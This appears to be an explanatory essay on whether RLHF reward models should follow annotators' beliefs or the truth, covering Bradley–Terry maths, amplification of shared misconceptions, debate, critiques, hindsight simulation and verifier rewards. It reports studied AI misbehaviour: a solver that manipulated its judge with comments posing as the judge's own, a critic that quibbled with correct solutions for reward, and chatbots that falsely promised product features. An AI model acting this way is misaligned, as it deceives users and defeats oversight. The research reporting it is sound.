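# Should Reward Models Track What Annotators Believe or What Is True?

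## What a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model gives each output of an AI system a score, and later training pushes the system toward outputs that score high. The model learns to score from the choices of annotators, people who compare or rate AI outputs to produce training data. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. After training on many thousands of such choices, the reward model can predict fairly well which of two new answers an annotator would pick. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF emerged for problems that are hard to specify and became famous through ChatGPT.

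Annotators are sometimes wrong about the facts. If their mistakes are random, a reward model that predicts their choices will still tend to favor correct answers. But if the mistakes are systematic, predicting annotators' choices and scoring answers for correctness become different goals, and a developer has to choose between them.

### How RLHF works

The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed the better behavior, usually within five seconds. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to score with a hand-written formula.

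Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a general-purpose language model at OpenAI. They produced the InstructGPT models in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 requests, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs and fitted a reward model to them. Finally, they trained the language model to raise its reward-model score, with a penalty for drifting away from the model from the first step. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what annotators compared, and a system that optimizes hard against it will find odd outputs that score well without being good answers.

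Developers now use RLHF alongside other training methods. The September 2026 version of Lambert's book treats it as one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. AI models now also supply many of the comparisons, though developers of the latest systems have not disclosed what proportion.

### The score gap is the log-odds of annotators' choices

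To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have the same score, annotators pick each one 50% of the time. With a gap of 1, they pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to every answer's score would not change any prediction.

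Now take a single pair of answers and suppose that a share p of annotators prefers a. Write d for the gap r(a) − r(b). Training picks the d that makes the observed choices most probable, which is to say the d that minimizes the average loss

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)).

The derivative of this expression with respect to d is σ(d) − p. It vanishes when σ(d) = p, and solving for d gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

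The right-hand side is the log-odds of the annotators' choices, which is how Ouyang and colleagues describe the difference in rewards. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a work on image generators, describes the same result more intuitively: training moves the model's win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data.

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern. With more than two answers, it also assumes that a single set of scores can match all the choice rates, which may not be true. If annotators prefer a to b 70% of the time and b to c 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry scores imply that they prefer a to c about 84% of the time. If the real figure is 60%, no set of scores fits all three rates, and training produces a compromise between them.

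The loss is calculated from a request, two outputs and a record of which one somebody picked, and it has no term for whether either output is true. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training fits the reward model to human preferences and "not the ground-truth reward, which is unobserved". Truth can therefore affect the scores only through annotators who recognize it.

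Annotators often do recognize whether an answer is accurate. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 did (21% of the time against 41%). Annotators can check answers to these tasks against the source, so the result is good evidence that RLHF passes on to the model what annotators can see. It is much weaker evidence about questions on which annotators hold a mistaken belief.

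Unlike a reward model, a verifier such as a proof checker or a unit test scores correctness without asking an annotator. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that if a verifier favors wrong answers, it was badly specified. A reward model that does so may be working as designed, since its scores are a "statistical footprint" of the feedback.

### A misconception that most annotators share

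Suppose a user asks why summers are hot. Two answers come back, alike in length, tone and clarity. One explains that the Earth's axis is tilted, which is correct. The other explains that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, which is a common misconception. Imagine that 70% of annotators hold it and pick the false answer, while the remaining 30% pick the true one. The fitted gap is

ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

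in favor of the false answer.

What the AI system then does with this gap depends on how hard the last step of RLHF pushes. In the standard idealization, training maximizes the average score minus 1/β times a measure of how far the system's output probabilities have moved from their starting values (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The number β is the optimization strength. Some papers, that of Ouyang and colleagues among them, use the same letter for the weight of the penalty, which is the reciprocal. The best solution has a simple form, as Shapira and colleagues set out: the trained system produces each answer with probability proportional to

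base probability × exp(βr),

where the base is the system as it stood before this step. For two answers it follows that training multiplies the starting odds by exp(βd). Since d is the log-odds of annotators' choices, the multiplier here is (0.7/0.3)^β.

| Optimization strength β | False answer, starting from 50% | False answer, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
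| 2 | 84% | 38% |
| 3 | 93% | 59% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

From even starting odds, β = 1 reproduces the annotators' own split, and a larger β exaggerates it. At β = 3 the system gives the false answer about 93% of the time, although three annotators in ten chose the right one. In the right-hand column, the base system gave the right answer nine times out of ten, but training against the reward model made it wrong more often than right once β passed about 2.6. These figures describe an ideal case, because real training algorithms only approximate this solution and a real reward model spreads what it has learned over many requests. The direction of the effect does not depend on these details. Shapira and colleagues prove conditions under which the same mechanism makes a system agree more with users' false beliefs.

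More annotators from the same population would not help. With 100 labels on this pair, the estimated gap is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.22. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to about 0.02, but the estimate stays at 0.85. This is called systematic error because the mistakes tend in the same direction, so collecting more labels does not average them out.

Random error, by contrast, shrinks the reward gap between the true and false answers without reversing it. If 90% of annotators would pick the true answer when paying attention, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 in favor of the truth. If tiredness or misclicks turn a fifth of all choices into coin flips, 82% of the labels go to the true answer and the gap drops to about 1.52. If half are coin flips, the share is 70% and the gap is 0.85. Even at 99% coin flips, a small gap in favor of the truth would remain, because coin flips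 pull the share toward one half but can't push it below. Developers can make up for the loss with more labels or a larger β.

Christiano and colleagues accounted for this kind of error by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator responds at random, however obvious the choice, and adjusting the formula to match. This correction works because random responses have a predictable effect on the share of labels each answer gets. The effect of a shared misconception can't be predicted in the same way. In the example with half the choices random, 70% of labels favored the true answer, while in the example with the misconception, 70% favored the false one. The reward model receives the same tally in both cases, so it fits the same reward gap in favor of the majority answer.

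Errors much smaller than a 70% misconception can also survive. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask what would happen if stressful working conditions shifted annotators' preferences slightly. In one of their cases, a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, whose choices shift by 15 percentage points. This moves the overall choice rate by three points, say from 50% to 53%, and the score gap by about 0.12. At β = 3, that is enough to turn an even split into 59 to 41. They chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the effect in a working RLHF pipeline.

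A bias can persist even when annotators don't influence one another, because a thousand people who independently make the same mistake still shift the average. Correlation among annotators is a separate problem because it reduces how much information their responses provide. If the thousand work in groups of 200 and responses within each group are mildly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), they provide about as much information as 48 independent people.

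Agreement between annotators is a poor way to detect these problems. Ouyang and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which they considered high for such a complex task. In the seasons example, where 70% of annotators hold the misconception, two randomly chosen annotators would agree 58% of the time. If 95% held it, agreement would rise to about 90%, and a quality check based on agreement would show an improvement.

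### Value, belief and fact in a single label

Annotators can pick the false answer about summer for different reasons, and the comparison data doesn't show which reason applied. One annotator may care a great deal about accuracy but be mistaken about what causes summer. Another may know that the tilt of the axis is responsible but pick the false answer because it is easier for a child to follow.

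An annotator's values and beliefs are distinct from each other and from the facts. Their values are how much they care about the properties an output can have, such as accuracy, brevity or kindness, whether or not they can tell that a given output has them. Their beliefs are what they think is true when they choose.

A toy formula shows how the first two combine. Let w be the weight an annotator puts on accuracy and q the probability they assign to the distance explanation being the right one. Let s be how much more readable they find that answer, and v how much they care about readability. The pull toward the distance answer is then

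w(2q − 1) + v·s.

An annotator with w = 2, q = 0.71 and no interest in readability feels a pull of about 0.85. So does an annotator with w = 1 who is certain that the distance explanation is wrong (q = 0) but for whom readability adds 1.85. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each would choose the false answer 70% of the time, and the actual cause of the seasons is not a term in the expression.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes, from an engineer's perspective, how information is lost when a judgment with many dimensions is compressed into one comparison. The comparison doesn't record the criteria behind the judgment, and a model may end up favoring long or polite answers instead of good ones. Labels also depend on the instructions annotators receive. When answers were helpful but potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators prioritize helpfulness while producing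 training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same person with the same beliefs could therefore label the same pair in opposite ways. Lambert adds that the preferred answer is often not correct, only less bad than the other.

A label may also reflect less than this scheme assumes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey research to argue that people asked about unfamiliar or value-laden matters often give an answer without having a stable preference. They accept the usual treatment of disagreement as random error, which aggregation removes, in cases where annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold settled views and use an interface that does not distort those views. Those conditions probably hold when one answer is plainly better than the other, but they may well not hold when annotators judge whether a reply is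 "appropriate".

Some comparisons have no factually correct answer, so annotators who disagree about them aren't mistaken. Lambert contrasts two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. If 70% of annotators prefer one of the poems, a reward gap of 0.85 in its favor correctly reflects their taste. The survey for economists warns, however, that pooled comparisons don't yield a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on which people and which pairs were included.

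Whether a shared belief counts as an error therefore depends on what the annotators are there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or, as a representative sample of the public, they may have the authority to decide how a system behaves. When a developer asks annotators whether most people would find a joke offensive, widely shared beliefs are what the developer wants to learn about. But when the question is why summers are hot, the annotators' votes are only evidence, and how good that evidence is depends on how much astronomy they know.

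Coyne considers a majority verdict defensible for factual questions because of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority of many independent voters is almost certain to be right if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. But when each voter is more likely to be wrong, taking a majority vote makes the false answer even more likely to win. If each annotator has a 30% chance of being right, a panel of five chooses the false answer about 84% of the time and a panel of 25 about 98% of the time. Training on the verdicts of five-person panels instead of individual choices would nearly double the reward gap in favor of the false answer, from 0.85 to 1.64.

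Most real requests raise questions of both fact and value. A reply to someone worried about a lump involves medical facts, but also tone, length and how much to say at once, and the annotator judges all of these with one click. Researchers give three main answers to what the reward model should do when that click rests on a false belief. The first is that it should reproduce annotators' judgments faithfully, while developers improve those judgments through more expert annotators, clearer instructions and tools for checking claims. The second is that verifiers and other independent checks should decide what is correct, and annotators should say only what they value. The third is that developers should model what each annotator believed when choosing, so that training can recover the values behind the choice without copying the mistake.

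## The case for reproducing annotators' judgments and improving the annotators

On the first of the three views, a reward model is an instrument for measuring human judgment, so it should predict what annotators choose, mistakes included. Opinion polls work the same way. Pollsters often find that respondents are wrong about some fact, such as the crime rate, but they still publish the answers people gave rather than the ones better-informed people would have given. Anyone who thinks the public is misinformed can try to inform it and then run the poll again. Similarly, if annotators think summer is hot because the Earth is nearer the Sun, the developer should show them the evidence before they choose and leave the scores alone afterwards.

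People who hold this view can accept that collecting more labels won't remove a misconception annotators share, and that training exaggerates it. They propose changing what annotators believe when they choose, so that a reward model that accurately predicts their choices also predicts the right answers. Whether this can work is largely an experimental question, and by late 2026 researchers had gathered a fair amount of evidence on it.

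### Reasons for leaving the labels alone

Suppose a company decides that its annotators are too easily impressed by confident advice about diet, and lowers the scores of confident answers to compensate. The company may be right, but the adjustment rests on its own opinions about nutrition and about its annotators' psychology. It could make the same adjustment if the annotators were right and it was wrong, or if the supposed error were a political opinion it disliked. It would be deciding what counts as true for all its users, by a method outsiders can't see. If it leaves the labels alone, critics can at least ask who the annotators were, what instructions they had and what they chose.

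Developers already have much of this power, which weakens the argument. They pick the annotators and write the instructions, and both choices can change which answer annotators prefer. Hiring experts instead of members of the public is also a decision about whose beliefs count. The argument is still a good reason to keep such decisions open to inspection, but a developer who corrects labels could do that too, by publishing the correction and the evidence for it.

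Many comparisons, like the one between the goldfish poems, also contain no mistake to correct. Anyone who corrects labels must first separate disagreements about taste or values from those that come from ignorance, and people will argue over which are which on the topics they care about most. A developer who only predicts labels can skip this step. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan written mostly at DeepMind, claims this sort of neutrality for its method, calling it "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" provided that users supply enough feedback.

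A faithful predictor is also easy to audit. Its scores imply how often annotators will choose each answer, and an auditor can check these rates against labels that the developer set aside before training. If the developer has deliberately moved the scores away from the labels, this check no longer works, and the auditor needs another source of truth to tell a good correction from a bad one. Leike and colleagues describe a related advantage of keeping the reward model separate from the system it trains, which is that developers can ask whether bad behavior comes from a wrong reward or from a system that failed to learn the right one.

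However, a reward model that has learned the seasons misconception perfectly will pass the audit. The audit also covers only outputs like those in the held-out set, and training pushes a system toward outputs that nobody has compared. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model kept raising its predicted score while its real score collapsed. They recommend collecting new feedback throughout training, so that people see the strange behavior and mark it down.

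Survey research offers other ways to fix errors where they arise. Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing labels before anyone trains on them, by showing annotators the same item weeks later, rewording it or swapping the order of the answers. In PRISM, an existing preference dataset, they found that about 20% of pairs of similar requests had received scores at least 15 points apart. When the measuring process is at fault, they advise researchers to "fix instrument or screen annotators". These tests identify people who have no settled opinion, but someone firmly convinced of the distance explanation will give the same answer every time and pass, so a shared false belief needs a different remedy.

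### What a person would approve of on reflection

Few people who hold this view want a reward model to copy an annotator's five-second click. In *Abstract approval-direction*, published on Arbital, Paul Christiano, first author of the Atari and backflip paper, describes an agent that takes whichever action its human operator would rate most highly "upon reflection". He contrasts this approval-directed agent with one that pursues a fixed goal of its own.

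In Christiano's example, one of two boxes contains a diamond, and an AI system must pick a box. If the operator thinks about the choice for at least as long as the system does, with at least as much evidence, then predicting the operator's opinion works as well as predicting where the diamond is. To judge an action well enough, he writes, "I need to know everything that AI system knows — and nothing more." The operator doesn't need to foresee the whole future or settle every question of value.

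This condition is still hard to meet. If a system trained on the operator's approval has seen a clue pointing to box A that the operator hasn't, it will still pick whichever box the operator favors. The seasons example has the same problem. A language model's training data includes the fact that Australia has winter in July, which the distance explanation can't account for, but an annotator may not think of it. Mentioning Australia before the annotator chooses would close that particular gap.

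Christiano sees two ways the plan could fail. First, training requires real judgments, so the reflection has to be fairly short, perhaps a week of work with AI assistants, and he considers it an open question whether that would inform a person well enough. Second, a system optimized for approval might find actions such that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment", in which case longer reflection wouldn't help.

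Leike and colleagues propose supplying the assistants through what they call recursive reward modeling. Users first train an agent on a task they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for instance, users would have to read and assess whole novels, which is slow and expensive. Assistants could summarize the plot, track how the characters develop and check the grammar, all simpler tasks than writing the book.

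The plan assumes that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". In computer science, for example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. If a system just answers "yes" when asked whether the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, judging that answer is as hard as answering the question. They think evaluation becomes easier again once the system has to explain its answer, because the annotator can then check the explanation.

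Splitting up the evaluation creates new problems. If no part covers whether the plot makes sense, training may push the plot in any direction, so Leike and colleagues suggest having another agent look for omissions. They say the plan is not guaranteed to succeed, and they leave open whether small errors grow from one stage to the next. The seasons misconception shows how they could. Annotators who hold it would train a fact-checking assistant to approve the distance explanation, and the assistant would then confirm the same mistake in the next system's answers.

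### AI-written critiques

The simplest kind of assistant points out mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used RLHF to train models to criticize AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks didn't involve code. This is direct evidence that assistance can reveal errors in labels that developers would otherwise have trained on.

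The critics sometimes described bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead annotators. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones. People who check a critic's claims can therefore filter out some of the false ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when such checking happens. A stronger AI model attempted programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right, as an annotator does in RLHF. For comparison, the judge also heard the stronger model defend its answer without a critic, a format known as consultancy.

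The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, raising a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points. In those pairings, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the system to repeat it. Most of the improvement came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the verdicts.

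In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. The judge summarized the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring, before relying on a critic, whether it beats the judge and whether the judge verifies its claims. Five pairings of AI models are a small basis for a general rule, and human annotators may behave differently.

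### Debate in front of a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving the judge two AI systems that argue for opposite answers. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

The first experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people argued over questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges reached 84% accuracy after a debate and 74% after a single consultant, and consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. With AI debaters the advantage disappeared (78% for debate, 80% for consultancy), partly because the AI systems of the time were bad at quoting useful evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate between AI systems raised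 human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, designed their study around false beliefs. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and roughly half of the 507 participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Somebody who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is more likely to accept a false statement about American policy toward them in the 1970s. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

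Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. With a single consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The debate group started ten points lower, so it finished only about nine points ahead, and guessing would give 50%. But for a reward model, it matters a great deal which side of 50% the labels fall on. These figures are averages over many questions, but if they described a single pair of answers, the score gap would move from 0.35 in favor of the false answer to 0.31 in favor of the true one. At β = 3, from even starting odds, the trained system would then give the true answer about 72% of the time instead of 26%. On any question where debate failed to persuade most people of the true answer, training would still favor the false one.

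Carro and colleagues also looked for ways to make the judges more accurate. Majority votes by small groups rose from 43% correct before the debate to 63% after it, while discussion among the judges added nothing. In a pooled sample, keeping only judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 74%, but it meant discarding many labels. Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Developers who use AI models to supply comparisons can't assume that what helps human judges will also help AI judges.

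A debate can also mislead people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. That side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. The devices moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI model, so the average device may have a smaller effect.

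Letting an opponent answer back did not cancel the effect. Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The stories themselves may explain some of this difference, because there were only four and each kept the same speaking order in every version. Participants who could tell which side had used a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who could not, but only 30% could tell. Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing checklists and explicit criteria from courtrooms and debating competitions, but they have not yet tried these in AI debates.

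### Training systems to win debates

Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use rhetorical tricks, but in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind let their model learn whatever tactics earned reward. They trained it to solve competition-style mathematics problems for a weaker, frozen AI judge that never saw the reference answers. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favor. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

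Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers did this. Rewards rose while accuracy fell. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, as in an ordinary RLHF comparison, made the problem appear sooner. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the reference answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two.

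This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave a critic little room to explain a subtle error. The critic also learned to quibble with correct solutions, though the prompt had asked it to confirm them, because quibbling earned reward. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrain them.

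This is somewhat encouraging for defenders of debate, since the method held up under the pressure that broke the ordinary setup. But the judge was an AI, and the problems had definite answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that plausible falsehoods may be much harder to expose in subjective fields.

### Making expert judgment go further

Developers could also replace poorly informed annotators with experts, but experts are expensive, and training may need scores for 100,000 or more outputs. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) have an expert write detailed assessments of a small number of outputs. A cheaper reward model learns to reproduce these assessments, including the reasoning, and then scores the remaining outputs. During training, the system drifts toward outputs that the reward model scores incorrectly, so the expert periodically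 assesses a new batch, and the reward model learns from those assessments too.

The benchmark for success was training on the expert's own score for every output. For short stories, the method recovered about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments, and all of it with three times fewer. For plans of AI safety experiments, the method recovered all of the improvement with ten times fewer. Reward models that learned only from the expert's numerical scores were much easier to exploit. This makes sense because an expert can explain in a written assessment that a plan failed because of a factual mistake and not its style, which a bare comparison leaves out.

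The "experts" in these experiments were Claude Opus models standing in for people, so the savings with human experts have not yet been measured. A reward model that copies an expert's reasoning will also copy the expert's mistakes. Ye and Benton offer a way to spread good judgment more widely once a developer has found it.

### Judging after the consequences are known

Annotators usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so they have to predict how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards a system for making those predictions more optimistic. They propose hindsight simulation, in which an AI model simulates what the user does after the conversation and what happens next, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing the result.

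Take a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution. In their scoring, buying nothing is worth 0, buying a set that lacks the feature is worth −1, and buying the cheapest set that has it is worth 1. If the customer gives a probability q that the set on offer is the right one, the purchase looks to be worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1.

If a chatbot falsely promises 8K and raises q from 0.3 to 0.9, this figure rises from −0.4 to 0.8. The purchase is still worth −1, because the television hasn't changed. Immediate feedback rewards the chatbot for raising q. Hindsight feedback depends on the simulated result, which the chatbot's claims can't change as long as the simulator doesn't take its facts from the conversation.

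Liang and colleagues trained chatbots both ways, using 10,000 comparisons per task made by a larger AI model acting as the evaluator. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the finished chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after those who bought had learned whether the product met their requirements.

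| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants could hardly tell the two chatbots apart, so their ratings at that point would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest one. Hindsight training also helped outside shopping. It raised the average score on a set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43.

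Shopping suits this method unusually well because whether a television has 8K resolution can be checked quickly and with certainty. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages, and the effects of medical or financial advice can take years to appear. They argue that the simulator needn't be perfect, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by deceiving anyone. That removes the incentive to persuade, but the chatbot would still be rewarded for recommending a supplement if the simulator wrongly predicted that it shortens colds. In this method, the simulated or recorded outcome provides the factual correction, and the annotator judges how good or bad that outcome is.

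## The case for rewarding correctness and asking annotators only about values

When a simulated outcome shows whether a television has 8K resolution, the customer only has to say how they feel about the purchase. Defenders of the second view would divide all feedback this way. Annotators would decide matters such as how blunt a reply should be, while accuracy would be checked against tests, measurements, records and trusted sources.

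Proponents start by arguing that a label is weak evidence about a fact. If two answers seem equally likely to be correct, and an annotator who gets 60% of such questions right picks one, the label multiplies the odds that this answer is correct by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, raising its probability from 50% to 60%. If a piece of code also has a 50% chance of being correct, and it passes a test that 99% of correct programs and only 5% of faulty ones pass, the odds go up by a factor of about 20 and the probability rises to 95%. On a question like the cause of the seasons, where 70% of annotators share a misconception, each vote for an answer is evidence against it. A developer who doesn't know which questions are like this will mistake those votes for evidence in the answer's favor.

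The harm of a wrong answer also depends on the facts, not on who believed it. A double dose of a blood thinner hurts the patient however many annotators approved the advice. Annotators who choose the mistaken explanation that summer comes from Earth being closer to the Sun mostly want a correct explanation, so a reward model that copies their choice works against what they want.

Outsiders can also inspect a test or a cited source more easily than the reasons behind many annotators' choices. This partly answers the worry that a developer who overrides labels decides in private what is true for everyone.

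### Rewards that a program can compute

Training on a verifier's scores usually begins with the AI system making several attempts at the same task. For code, a program runs each attempt on inputs whose correct outputs the developer already knows. For a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker accepts the attempt only if every step follows from earlier ones. A successful attempt scores 1 and a failed one scores 0. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, then subtracts the group's average from each score and makes attempts with a positive result more likely. If one of four attempts passes, it gets 0.75 and the others get −0.25 each.

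Verifiers can also score AI agents that act through software. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service simulator that compares the final state of a database with the correct one. An agent that confirms a booking that never went through gets no reward, though an annotator reading the conversation might have given it full marks.

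In the seasons example, stronger optimization for such a reward makes the true answer more likely instead of less. If a verifier could score the true answer 1 and the false answer 0, the idealized solution would multiply the odds of the true answer by exp(β). At β = 3, a system that started from even odds would give the true answer 95% of the time. When trained at the same strength on the annotators' choices, it gave the false answer 93% of the time.

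### Rewards from events that resolve later

A forecast of next month's election can't be checked with a unit test, but it can be checked against the result. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a training method. The researchers froze a collection of news articles at a certain date and generated yes-or-no questions about later events. A language model, Qwen3-32B, read only the earlier articles and gave a probability for each event. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read later articles and decided whether the event had happened. The researchers used past events whose outcomes all came after the period covered by Qwen's original training data.

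If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, a forecast of probability p earns

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

A forecast of 90% earns −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. When the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected reward of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, so the best policy is to report the true chance. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% earns −0.61 on average, while 90% earns −0.76 and 50% earns −0.69.

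Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions, with four forecasts per question. They tested it on 500 later questions of the same kind and on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, and calibration error measures how far stated probabilities differ from actual frequencies. Lower is better for both.

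| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Answering 50% to every question would give a Brier score of 0.25, so the original model was hardly better than that. After training, which used no annotator judgments about which forecasts looked convincing, it also beat a model about seven times its size.

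A language model still determined the outcomes used in training by reading the news. This model never saw the forecasts, so the system in training couldn't gain by persuading it, as with the simulated outcomes in the shopping study. Any systematic mistakes it made, such as taking announced mergers for completed ones, would still distort the rewards. The researchers also discarded questions that the model could not resolve with high confidence, which leaves out the messier events that people often want advice about.

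### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation may contain thirty claims, four of which are false. To reward accuracy in such a text, developers use a language model to split it into claims, search for evidence on each one, and have a model decide whether the evidence supports the claim. If the evidence supports S of T claims, the simplest reward is S/T.

This reward has an easy exploit, because a response with one safe claim scores 100%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that designers add terms for detail and relevance to prevent overly short responses. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the reward is

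S/(T + 1) + c₁ ln(1 + S) + c₂ Q,

where Q is 1 if a language model judges the response better than the base model's own response and 0 otherwise. The weights c₁ and c₂ set how much detail and quality count. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a stricter rule, under which a response earns 1 if the retrieved evidence contradicts nothing in it and 0 otherwise. A single error among forty claims then costs as much as forty errors. The strict rule is more lenient in one respect, since a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts does no harm.

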